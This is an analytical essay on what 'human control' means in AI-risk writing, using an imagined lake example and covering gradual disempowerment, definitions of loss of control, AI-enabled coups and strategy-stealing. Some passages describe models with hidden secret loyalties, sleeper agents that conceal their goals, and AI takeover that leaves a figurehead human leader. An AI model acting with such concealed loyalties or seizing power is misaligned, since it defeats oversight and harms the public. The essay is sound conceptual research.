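# What "humans remain in control" means in writing about AI risk

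## What do people mean when they say humans remain in control?

Researchers, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and governments often write about AI risk in terms of control. They say that humans must remain in control as AI systems grow more capable, or that humans may lose control of those systems or of the future as a whole. They seldom specify which humans they mean, what those humans control, or what counts as controlling it, so whether a claim is true can depend on how it is read.

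The heads of large AI companies used the phrase repeatedly in November 2026. Early in the month Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that "People should always be in control of the future", ANI reported. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, wrote that he found it hard to imagine a world in which "humanity can maintain control" over AI that improves itself without restraint. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and hoped for a future in which "all humans have greater agency and empowerment", according to TheWrap. On 30 November OpenAI published a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They wanted people to "remain in control of the future" and wanted to preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future".

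These sentences variously place control with people, humanity, all humans and the individual. OpenAI lists the individual's agency and humanity's control together, as if securing one would secure the other. But the two can conflict. OpenAI's own proposal for a shared limit on how capable AI may become would take choices away from individual developers and customers for the sake of humanity's control. "People" is the loosest of these terms. Read literally, people are in control of the future even if only a dozen of them are. Altman evidently means more than that, since he has also warned against concentrating the power of advanced AI in a few companies or countries, but the sentence about people does not exclude control by so few.

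Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, responded that same month after press reports linked his company with the view that humanity should cede some decisions to AI. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* printed in full, he objected to a "frequent conflation" between letting AI govern the world and letting it carry out particular tasks from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He called AI government a terrible idea and wanted legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, but he had mixed views about automating tasks. He also accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans like "human control and agency" while building the same products as everyone else. Amodei has a commercial interest in that accusation, but his distinction doesn't depend on it. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car no longer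 steers but still chooses the destination.

### Superintelligence, alignment and gradual disempowerment

Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* defines superintelligence, a word that Altman and Wang both use, roughly as AI that far outstrips the best human minds in virtually every domain. Wang describes it as arriving. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, which NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) describes as the stage at which AI models advance without human input. Wang expects that AI could then speed up nearly every field beyond what people can understand or monitor, which is why the question of control comes up.

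Much of the technical work on AI safety aims at alignment, a word that also has several uses. An AI system has intent alignment when it tries to do what the person or organization it works for wants. Such a system may still make mistakes, and an assistant that faithfully serves one company may do so at the expense of everybody outside it. Intent alignment therefore doesn't determine who ends up in control of what, and OpenAI acknowledges in its statement that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control.

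*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of how humans could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people fairly well today because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people as workers and taxpayers. Labour has received around 60 percent of US economic output for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 percent of that output. If AI did most work more cheaply, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and firms and governments would have much less reason to attend to what workers want. As people lost economic power, they would also lose influence over policy and culture. In the milder outcome, called relative disempowerment, people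 keep considerable wealth but have a shrinking role in economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. This account is a hypothesis about mechanisms and incentives, and the labour share it cites has so far held steady.

Kulveit and colleagues also use "alignment" more broadly than the definition above, to mean the degree to which a system, such as a chatbot or an economy, satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. Every AI system in a country could therefore have intent alignment while the country's economy was losing its alignment with human preferences. This seems contradictory only if "alignment" is taken to mean the same thing in both cases.

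### A shared term without a shared definition

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely establish what control is or what people would lose. They find many definitions of *losing* control in the literature. Some authors define it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI system, and others as AI systems operating outside human control. The second definition is circular because it relies on the word "control". Stix and colleagues, whom they discuss, had already regretted the lack of an actionable definition and proposed sorting cases by severity and persistence, but this scheme doesn't explain what control is either. Meanwhile, companies use the term in their safety policies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, treats loss of control as one of two major categories of risk, alongside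 malicious use.

The complaint applies to only one body of writing. Chin and colleagues found the gap there by reading, without a systematic count of papers. They cite engineers, soldiers, managers and psychologists who have defined control for their own purposes. They also discuss Nyholm, who has distinguished direct from indirect control of AI, and robust from fragile control.

Some evidence suggests that people who use AI day to day have no common understanding of human control either. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) studied two newly formed Reddit communities about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Members of r/openclaw discuss OpenClaw, software for running an agent on one's own machine, while r/moltbook is about Moltbook, a social platform where agents post and humans mostly watch. Shi and DiFranzo collected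 865 posts and 1,868 comments from 1 January to 6 February 2026 and built 698 discussion threads from them, split almost evenly between the communities. They ran a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by words that tend to occur together, and settled on three topics. A single analyst assigned each topic to a theme, such as "human control and oversight" or "task delegation".

In the model that covered both communities, human control accounted for about 55 percent of the material from r/openclaw and 20 percent of that from r/moltbook. The distance between the two communities' distributions was 0.418, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and random shuffling of the data rarely produced a distance that large (p = 0.0005). Shi and DiFranzo conclude that "human control" is an anchor term for both groups, but that they don't share a definition of it. They argue that people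 who deploy agents use it to mean guardrails (permissions, limits on what an agent may execute, and ways to undo its actions), while people who watch agents socialise use it to mean legitimacy (who is speaking, who answers for what an agent posts, and how far to trust it).

The data show quite firmly that the two groups talked about different things, but Shi and DiFranzo rely on their own interpretation of the threads to conclude that the groups meant different things by "human control". The word "control" appears in none of the lists of top words for their topics; the analyst supplied it as a label. The names of the two platforms do appear in those lists, which by itself would help to separate the communities in the analysis. The dominant theme for r/moltbook in the joint model, at 79 percent, is reliability and execution risk, which is an odd fit for a community that supposedly understood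 control as legitimacy. Both communities became active only on 30 January, so the data cover about a week of real activity, as Shi and DiFranzo partly acknowledge when they call the window short. Their study is a reasonable illustration of how two groups can use one phrase for different ideas, but weak evidence of how common that is.

### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. A goal here is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. Failing to travel faster than light is not a loss of control, because nobody can plausibly attain that goal. A lottery winner does not control winning, because they could not do it reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise, however much people want it, because it would happen anyway.

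Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goal an entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach it a system. An entity may be a person, a company, a state, a loose community such as the world's mathematicians, or even an AI system that pursues goals of its own. They derive four requirements from the definition, and one of their examples, an office that someone wants to keep within two degrees of 20°C, illustrates the first three. First, someone must be able to set the target and change it when circumstances or wishes change. Second, the system must run a working control loop: it repeatedly senses the temperature, decides what to do and intervenes. Third, it needs enough capacity to handle the conditions around it, a requirement taken from the cyberneticist Ashby, who called it requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks this capacity, and so does a thermostat that takes one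 reading a year. The fourth requirement, goal alignment, matters when parts of a system have goals of their own. A delivery company that wants parcels to arrive on time needs drivers whose goals at work contribute to that, but their goals outside work, such as learning the guitar, don't have to.

Chin and colleagues also define control formally. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* can reliably reach it. An entity controls a goal *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" for some system *s* available to it. An entity is in control without qualification if *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" for every pair of goal and system that it actually adopts. An entity can control a goal and still fail to reach it, because a reliable system is not certain to succeed. It can also control one goal but not another. For example, the delivery company controls when the parcels arrive but lets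 its drivers decide how to handle the truck.

People can pass the unqualified version of the test by wanting less. A population that had stopped setting goals for its economy or its government, and now chose only what to have for dinner, could still reach every goal it took up. Chin and colleagues address this by counting the loss of the ability to set goals in some domain as a partial loss of control. Judging control by their definition therefore means looking at the goals people can no longer set, as well as at their success with the ones they have.

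The most useful distinction in Chin and colleagues' paper is between losing control of AI and losing control of what people care about. Most of the writers they survey have the first in mind, where an AI system escapes human constraint. Chin and colleagues are more concerned with the second, which includes control of the food supply, friendships, and the quality of products and services. They observe that a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry even after a great harvest, and that people might similarly control AI but be unable to get what they need from it. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, as when courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence lose some control over justice. Writers often suggest that losing control of AI leads to losing control of everything else, but they don't make clear how.

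Chin and colleagues insist on always asking who is in control and at what level. They separate three scales: individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity. A government that uses AI against its critics may strengthen its own control and weaken that of its citizens. Several parties can also lose control at once, for instance when many companies depend on the same few AI providers and those providers fail. The definition is harder to apply to humanity than to a thermostat. Humanity has no board or parliament that sets its goals, and Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer a large group's goals from its behaviour, which they admit is rather subjective. An observer who infers humanity's goals from where humanity is heading will too easily conclude that it is in control.

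### Who controls what, how far, and how

A claim that humans are in control is incomplete until it specifies who controls what, to what degree, and how their choices affect the result. In an invented example, a hundred households live on the fish from a shared lake, and each has an AI steward that fishes for it. Every steward has intent alignment and enough skill to carry out its orders, so it does what its household intends. None of them lies, disobeys or pursues goals of its own. Are humans in control of the lake?

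"Humans" can mean some humans or humanity as a whole. Control by some humans means that at least one person or small group directs what happens, whatever the position of everyone else. If a single household owned the only boats and decided how much fish everyone took, humans would control the lake in this sense, even though the other ninety-nine households had no say. Collective control means that humanity directs what happens by acting together through some procedure. On the lake, that would require something like a meeting of all the households, with the power to make decisions that bind the stewards. Amodei's call for legitimate democratic processes is a call for collective control, while Altman's "people" could refer to some humans or to humanity as a whole.

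The next blanks, what and to what degree, depend on each other. A household may have complete control over its steward, a good deal over its own catch, and hardly any over how many fish the lake will hold in ten years. Influence share and steering are also easy to confuse. Humans' influence share is the fraction of all power over outcomes that they hold, counted in resources, votes or decisions. Steering is using influence to move the whole in a chosen direction. The households might hold all the influence, since no fish is caught except on a household's orders. But they aren't steering if each thinks only of its own supper and the fish stock depends on the combined effect of a hundred separate orders.

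Human control can be actual or counterfactual. People have actual control when their choices are now shaping what happens, and counterfactual control when different choices would change what happens, even if they never make them. A household that left every decision to its steward years ago, and has not looked at the lake since, may have only counterfactual control, because the steward would stop if someone told it to but nobody does. Chin and colleagues define control as an ability, which people can have without ever using, so their definition is closer to counterfactual control on this point.

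A further question is whether people get what they want or bring it about. People have outcome satisfaction when what happens is what they want, whatever caused it. They have authorship when it results from their own deliberation and decision. Suppose the lake stays full of fish because the stewards plan well on their own, using the wide discretion their households gave them. The households have outcome satisfaction. They would have authorship if they had discussed what kind of lake they wanted and chosen this one. "Setting and getting goals" combines parts of both ideas, since people must choose the goal themselves but a machine may do all the work of reaching it.

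People can have control in some of these senses and lack it in others, so an argument that starts with control in one sense and ends with control in another needs an extra premise to connect them. For example, someone might argue that because every steward does what its household intends, the households together control the lake. The premise is true, but the conclusion is about collective control. It follows only with the added assumption, which is not part of the description of the lake, that the households have a procedure for agreeing on a total catch and that each will tell its steward to keep to it.

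## Which humans have to be in control?

The claim that humans control the lake can mean that some humans control it, that humans control it collectively, or that each household directs something of its own. OpenAI's leaders probably mean control by each human when they write about individual agency.

Control by some humans requires that at least one person directs events. Control by each human requires that every person directs something, though what they direct may differ from person to person. Collective control is a claim about the group and doesn't specify what any particular person directs.

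In the lake example, each reading can hold while the other two fail. Suppose one household owns all hundred stewards and decides how much fish everyone gets. Some human then directs events, but the other ninety-nine households decide nothing, separately or together. Suppose instead that every household has its own steward and the households never meet. Each directs its own catch, but no household chooses how many fish are left, and neither do the households as a group. Finally, suppose the households meet every spring and vote on everything, down to each boat's hours and what each family may keep. They direct the lake together, but no household directs its own fishing or can decide a vote alone.

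If "humans remain in control" means that each person has control, the definition needs to set a minimum, since even a prisoner decides when to sit down. Control means little unless it covers important matters, such as a person's work and home.

A reading that requires less for humans to be in control also makes control harder to lose. If some human has to direct events, humans lose control only when nobody does. If each human has to direct something important, humans are not in control when even one person doesn't, which is surely the case already.

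### Disempowerment and the lone dictator

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes three ways people could lose power if AI systems seized it: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. He builds on a distinction between power over others and power to act.

Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or without regard to them. A coach who drills a willing team has power over the players without dominating them. AI systems could dominate people without giving them orders, because being able to give orders is enough. Bales thinks a takeover would plausibly bring about domination in this sense, so he concentrates on whether the systems would use their power.

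People are incapacitated when AI systems undermine their ability to build a good life, for instance by making it harder to get food and shelter or to form social connections. Humanity as a whole is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation because AI systems play the key role in deciding how society develops.

A dictatorship doesn't count as disenfranchisement by this definition. Bales writes that disenfranchisement would exclude human influence of every kind, whether people exercised it through democratic consultation, "the dictatorial whims of a single human" or any other process with humans at its centre. Only the total amount of human influence matters, and that is the same whether one person has all of it or eight billion people share it.

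At the start of his paper, Bales mentions that a group of humans could use AI to seize power and disempower everyone else, but he sets this possibility aside to study takeover by AI. He also notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from a loss of democratic control. His category suits his purpose, but "humanity has not been disenfranchised" doesn't mean that most people have any say.

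Bales's three forms match the three readings only roughly. Even control by some humans fails under complete disenfranchisement, and incapacitation removes much of what each human needs to be in control. But collective control can fail without any of the three forms. If a hundred households fish a lake freely and never meet, nobody dominates them, they can feed themselves, and humans alone determine the state of the lake, but the households don't direct it together. Bales relates disenfranchisement to losing the ability to act with others towards shared ends, but people living under a dictator can lose that ability without being disenfranchised by his definition.

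### "Outside of anyone's control"

Policy documents more often refer to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, applies the term when at least one general-purpose AI system operates "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes it, also uses the word "anyone's" but has "no clear path to regaining control" instead of the condition about cost.

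Because of that word, control by a single person is enough. Suppose a general commands all the world's most capable AI systems and they obey him. No loss of control has occurred, whatever has happened to everybody else, because the systems are under someone's control. Bales's definition has the same result, although it concerns influence over civilisation rather than control of AI systems. The general must really be able to direct the systems, however. If they obeyed him only for as long as it suited them, they would already be outside his control.

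Other definitions refer to different humans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to AI systems that come to operate "outside of human control", which leaves all three readings open. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that *Signals in the Noise* also quotes, asks whether "the human operator" can still prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to a safe state. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

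The choice of definition matters if, for example, a thief steals an AI system from the company that built it and successfully runs it for his own ends. Someone still controls the system, so this isn't loss of control under the Safety Report's definition. It is under the developer-based definition, because the developers can no longer steer the system. The operator-based definition is unclear here, because the thief operates the system but nobody authorised him to.

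A narrow definition can still suit a particular purpose. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's wording for emergency planning because that wording excludes everything short of catastrophic or existential risk. People planning for a runaway AI system need to know whether anyone can stop it, even if that person is a tyrant. But they can't treat the absence of such an emergency as evidence that humanity is in control.

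### How obedient AI could concentrate power

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) claimed that a small group using AI to gain power over everyone else was a more likely threat than AI turning against humanity. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the most detailed recent case for this concern in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power over a country, including an established democracy. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

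They argue that even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy running, and that these people can refuse. If AI systems replaced them and obeyed one leader, that check would disappear. They see the greatest danger in the military, where competition with rivals could push governments to deploy autonomous weapons before they had adequate safeguards. But loyal AI in the civil service could also help a head of state monitor opponents and censor critics, and strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' work. The leader could eventually replace even loyal human supporters. The leader's plan depends on the AI systems having intent alignment.

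An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the law or its official employer while advancing someone else's interests. A chief executive could instruct a company's AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after that, and so on until the armed forces were using models that had it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. These demonstrations make the idea more than speculation, but they don't establish that a hidden loyalty would survive several generations of models and the testing that a cautious military would carry out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also expect careful testing, but they doubt it would find the loyalty if the company were far ahead of its inspectors.

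The remaining mechanism is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials might reserve the most capable systems for themselves, citing security or productivity. They could then develop weapons without employing anyone who might blow the whistle, or hack into military robots that the state had already deployed. They might not need many robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for business access to large language models. The figure shows how few firms could withhold access, but those companies were selling their models widely.

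The mechanisms reinforce each other. In a fictional scenario set in 2030, Dr Nathan Reeves runs the US government's centralised AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, has those systems build a secret loyalty into every later model, and finally orders combat robots to surround the White House.

Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup of this kind, so the case rests on reasoning about incentives and comparison with ordinary coups. The argument about loyalty is the most convincing part because it identifies a specific limit on rulers, their need for other people's cooperation, and explains how AI could remove it. Kulveit and colleagues point to the same need when they argue that governments attend to people who work and pay taxes, although their account doesn't involve a plot.

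Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, made a similar point more bluntly in a post on 8 September 2026. According to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026), he wrote that AI companies can't control even today's systems, and that if they did succeed, they would have created "superintelligences obedient to the commands and values of a tiny handful of people".

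Such a regime could also last. Human supporters may change their minds, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a regime could save one AI model that was completely loyal and regularly swap the AI systems working for it for new copies of that model.

### Is rule by some humans better than rule by none?

Davidson (2025) leans towards preferring an AI ruler to a human one in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he describes as a rough research note. He expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because developers can reward good behaviour and monitor AI far more closely than evolution or society monitored people.

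He then argues that the comparison should be between a person who would seize the world and an AI system that would, rather than between a random person and a random AI system. The values of future AI systems are very uncertain, so they could be better than human values on average and still include more extremely bad cases. If only agents with bad values seize power, an AI that does so could therefore be worse than a human who does. Davidson doubts that selection works quite like this, because he thinks whether an agent takes over depends more on its respect for law and other people's freedom than on its long-term goals. Developers might therefore fail to instil this respect in an AI system but succeed in giving it fairly decent goals. He also worries about which humans would seize power, since people willing to take over the world are more likely than most to be callous or self-obsessed,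 and humans are more prone than AI to sadism and revenge.

Davidson himself gives a substantial reason for doubt. Developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity, with much less training in honesty and kindness. A system trained this way might use the future for something with almost no value to humans.

Participants in a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, raised other objections. One argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to go extinct, whereas an AI system that had taken over would have unpredictable goals, many of which would lead to extinction. Another responded that nobody has ever held as much power as a human takeover would give. Past conquerors had to treat some people decently because they needed their cooperation, but a ruler who could replace anyone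 with AI would not have to. A participant also pointed out that tyranny, unlike extinction, leaves open the possibility of a better world later. This is a strong reason to prefer tyranny to extinction, but it is weaker if loyal AI can make tyranny permanent, and it doesn't apply to an AI takeover that people survive.

Davidson had suggested that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. In the discussion of the coups report, a commenter replied that, on those numbers, a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen, because it would end the competition that makes an AI takeover likely. Count an AI takeover as a loss of 1, a human takeover as a loss of 0.1 and no takeover as 0, and let *p* be the probability of an AI takeover if no human seizes power first. The expected loss without a human takeover is then *p*, so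 a human takeover that reliably prevents an AI takeover is better whenever *p* is above 10 percent.

This calculation assumes that *p* is the same in futures where a coup could succeed as in other futures. Another participant argued that it would be lower. Anyone who stages a coup with AI has to trust the AI with enormous power, with few humans willing to help keep it in check. If the AI then hands that power to the plotter, alignment has probably gone well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. To use invented numbers, *p* might be 30 percent across all futures but only 5 percent in those where the plotter's AI would obey. In those futures, a coup loses 0.1 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.05. Participants also disagreed about how much a coup in one country would slow an international race.

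One of them raised a case that neither side's numbers cover. After a coup, AI systems might keep a human leader in place only because it was convenient for international politics, while the leader believed he was in charge. The participant asked whether this would be a human takeover or an AI takeover. Under the reading of "anyone's control" given above, it would be an AI takeover, because the leader couldn't direct the systems once he was no longer useful to them.

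The dispute is about which outcome would be worse. Someone can think that rule by a human dictator would be far better than extinction and still deny that it would leave humanity in control.

### Can humanity be a controller at all?

Collective control poses a separate problem because humanity may have no common will for events to follow. Power is very unequal today. According to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But even a vote in which everyone has an equal say can fail to produce a collective choice.

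Suppose the households have money for one project. They can restore the reed beds where fish breed (A), build a hatchery (B) or admit paying visitors (C). One household chairs the meeting and doesn't vote, and the other ninety-nine form three equal blocs with these preferences:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 households | A: reed beds | B: hatchery | C: visitors |
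| 33 households | B: hatchery | C: visitors | A: reed beds |
| 33 households | C: visitors | A: reed beds | B: hatchery |

The reed beds beat the hatchery by 66 votes to 33, because the first and third blocs prefer them. The hatchery beats the visitors by the same margin, and the visitors beat the reed beds. Every household has a clear order of preference, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever project the households choose, two-thirds of them would have preferred the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

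The household that chairs the meeting can exploit this. If the meeting votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, the project held back until the second vote always wins. A chair that wants the hatchery has the meeting vote first between the reed beds and the visitors. The visitors win, and then the hatchery beats them. Everyone has voted freely and equally, and the group appears to be in control, but one household has decided the outcome.

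An odd number of voters won't produce a cycle if the options lie along a single scale, such as how many fish to catch, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed that the middle voter's favourite then wins. But choices about the future of civilisation rarely lie along a single scale.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit ask the more general question of when a group is an agent in its own right. They require it to have beliefs about how things are and aims for how things should be, and to be able to process these and act on them when the world doesn't match its aims. It must do this fairly rationally, which includes keeping its beliefs and aims consistent with one another. A well-run company can meet these conditions, unlike a crowd leaving a stadium.

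Voting can produce inconsistent decisions even when every voter is consistent. Suppose the households on the lake vote on whether the fish stock is falling, whether a falling stock would require a smaller catch, and whether to reduce the catch. The first bloc votes yes on all three. The second agrees that the stock is falling but denies that this would require a smaller catch, so it votes against a reduction. The third agrees that a falling stock would require a smaller catch but denies that the stock is falling, so it also votes against a reduction. Majorities therefore hold that the stock is falling and that a falling stock requires a smaller catch, but a majority also votes against reducing the catch.

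This problem goes beyond simple majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, on connected questions like these, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, count everyone equally, treat all propositions alike, and always produce complete and consistent collective views. A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these requirements. For example, the households could vote only on the two premises and accept whatever follows. They would then reduce the catch, even though two-thirds of them oppose doing so. A group that forms its views in this way can be an agent, but it needs rules that its members accept even when they dislike the result.

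Chin and colleagues recognise that humanity differs in kind from an organised group, since it has no defined seat of authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop. Its goals emerge as billions of people and their institutions interact through culture, markets and competition between ideas. They still think humanity can have control, which at this scale means a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. They cite the United Nations' development goals and the Kyoto Protocol as goals set on humanity's behalf, and suggest that the slowness of such institutions may be an advantage because it leaves time for careful thought. In their best example, humanity detected that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, collectively decided to ban them and put the ban into effect, after which the layer gradually began to recover.

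Chin and colleagues also describe how humanity could lose this capacity. Ideologies that favour letting AI succeed humanity have gained some momentum, and one of them could persuade people to give up setting goals. A less visible danger is that AI increasingly selects which ideas people encounter. They cite a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of X, in which switching on the platform's algorithmic feed made people's political attitudes more conservative. The change persisted after they switched the feed off. The experiment measured individual attitudes on one platform, so it supports the claim about humanity's goals only indirectly.

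The ozone treaty suggests that humanity can come close to List and Pettit's conditions on a single issue, with states acting for their populations. It doesn't show that humanity is a lasting agent with consistent aims across issues. Saying that humanity's goals emerge doesn't help much either. A hundred households that never meet might together empty a lake, but nobody would call that their goal. Emergent goals count as goals that humanity sets only if people have some way to notice what their actions are leading to and change it together.

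### Ruling out what almost nobody wants

On a weaker reading, collective control may require only that humanity can rule out outcomes that almost nobody wants, such as its own extinction. Humanity wouldn't need to agree on the best future, or even rank possible futures consistently.

The cycle on the lake doesn't prevent this. If we add a fourth option, draining the lake, and every household ranks it last, it loses every vote by 99 to 0, even though the households still can't settle on one of the other three. Near-unanimous preferences are also much less likely to form a cycle. If every household ranks the options consistently, each must disagree with at least one step in any cycle, so the percentages of households that disagree at each step must add up to at least 100. If no more than 1 percent disagree at any step, a cycle needs at least 100 options.

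Ordinary majority voting doesn't always provide this protection. Suppose the fourth option is the same hatchery at twice the price, instead of draining the lake. Every household ranks it just behind the cheaper hatchery. The chair first puts the reed beds against the cheaper hatchery, and the reed beds win. The visitors then beat the reed beds. Finally, the expensive hatchery beats the visitors by 66 to 33, because the first two blocs prefer either hatchery to visitors. The households end up with the expensive hatchery, although all ninety-nine prefer the cheaper one. To prevent this, they would need a further rule that removes any option if almost everyone prefers some other available option to it.

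The weaker reading also distinguishes control by humanity from control by a dictator. If one household owns every steward and happens to want a healthy lake, the lake won't end up empty. But the other ninety-nine households haven't ruled out the empty lake they all fear, because they couldn't have stopped the owner from emptying it. For humanity to be in control even in this limited sense, people other than the ruler must be able to block the outcome they all fear.

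"Almost nobody" is harder to define. Supporters of AI succession are presumably a small minority, so on this reading the rest of humanity should be able to stop them. But the reading doesn't cover a proposal that a fifth of the world wants and the rest detest. Humanity could therefore count as in control even if a small elite made nearly every important decision, as long as the elite avoided the few outcomes almost everyone rejects and people could stop it if it didn't. The weaker reading is best understood as a minimum requirement for human control.

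Even this minimum may be hard to meet. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a civilisation could head towards outcomes no one wants even if AI systems were aligned to particular people or groups. He thought the likely result would look like growth for growth's sake. If he is right, people could keep their AI systems obedient and still be unable to stop something they all oppose.

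## Does keeping a share of influence mean steering where things go?

Duvenaud worried that people could have obedient AI systems and still end up with an outcome none of them wanted. This could happen even if people kept all their influence, if they never used it to steer.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit draws a similar distinction, between influence and control, in *On the People's Terms*. According to his chapter *Democratic control* (2012), people control their state only if they have influence over it and this influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. Pettit takes control in general to be influence that imposes a direction or pattern on a process, as Sean Ingham (2015) explains in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*. Someone waving their arms in the middle of a junction influences the traffic but only causes chaos, whereas a police officer doing the same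 imposes a pattern on the traffic and so controls it. Control in Pettit's sense is close to steering, although he also requires that everyone willing to live on equal terms with others actually accept the direction.

Ingham doubts that a diverse society has any direction that both its hedge fund managers and its assembly-line workers would accept. He also shows that a citizen's influence can move policy away from what she accepts. In Pettit's model of democracy, the government may choose any policy that complies with the norms everyone accepts. Suppose it can choose X, Y or Z, and likes Z best and Y least. Two citizens share a norm that rules out Z, and one of them also accepts a norm that permits only Y. The government picks X, which that citizen finds unacceptable. She then drops both norms and adopts one that permits only X. Both citizens still reject Z, but they no longer share a norm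 against it, so the government switches to Z. Her change of mind has replaced the policy she now accepts with one she rejects.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano imagines that humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and that unaligned AI, which pursues goals people don't share, controls the other 1 percent. He asks whether humans can then expect at least 99 percent of the universe's resources to eventually go to things they like.

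Christiano, using an argument from Jessica Taylor, divides the humans into 99 groups, each with 1 percent of the resources. If every group can acquire influence as effectively as the AI, which has the remaining 1 percent, there are a hundred equal competitors for a fixed total of influence. By symmetry, each can expect to end up with 1 percent of it, so the human groups together can expect to keep 99 percent.

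The strategy-stealing assumption justifies treating the groups equally. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". "Stealing" is a term from game theory and doesn't involve spying. Christiano expects the humans' own AI to find good plans by methods that work as well as the unaligned AI's. For example, if an unaligned AI can get rich by running a business, an aligned AI can run the same kind of business and give its users the money.

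Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Money in the bank is flexible until it is spent on, say, a monument. Christiano includes this condition because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants only paperclips already does. The humans he describes are therefore building up their ability to steer, but may not yet have decided where to go.

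### When humans can't match the AI

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers alignment the most important. If people can build very capable AI but can't give it their own goals, building it is a good strategy only for someone whose goals happen to match the AI's.

Several other failures arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others. People may be easier to persuade of a simple ideology than of subtle values. Institutions may work better when they pursue certain kinds of goals, and agents may cooperate more easily when their goals are easy to state. Values also drift from one generation to the next, so a sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had little chance of achieving them. This drift worries Christiano less, because he sympathises with future generations and thinks they may be wiser.

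Humans are also vulnerable in ways that an AI may not be. They need to stay alive, so a rival can threaten them with a plague, and they want to keep talking to each other, which exposes them to manipulation. A rival that doesn't care whether the world survives can take risks that humans would refuse, or demand concessions in return for not destroying it. Christiano also considers the odd possibility that civilisations like ours exist inside simulations, but sees no particular reason why this would break the assumption.

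Finally, people want things other than influence over the distant future. Suppose humans hold 99 percent of resources and devote a tenth of them to gaining such influence, while the AI holds 1 percent and devotes all of it. The AI then gets 1 part of the influence to the humans' 9.9, or about 9 percent (Christiano rounds this to 10). He regards this as a one-time advantage for the AI, and the majority might recover its loss by taxing those who save.

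Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to be worth acting on. He adds that a large majority of humans could stop a minority from doing something bad, without having to copy it. That is a good point, but it relies on the majority acting together, whereas in the symmetry argument the human groups are separate competitors.

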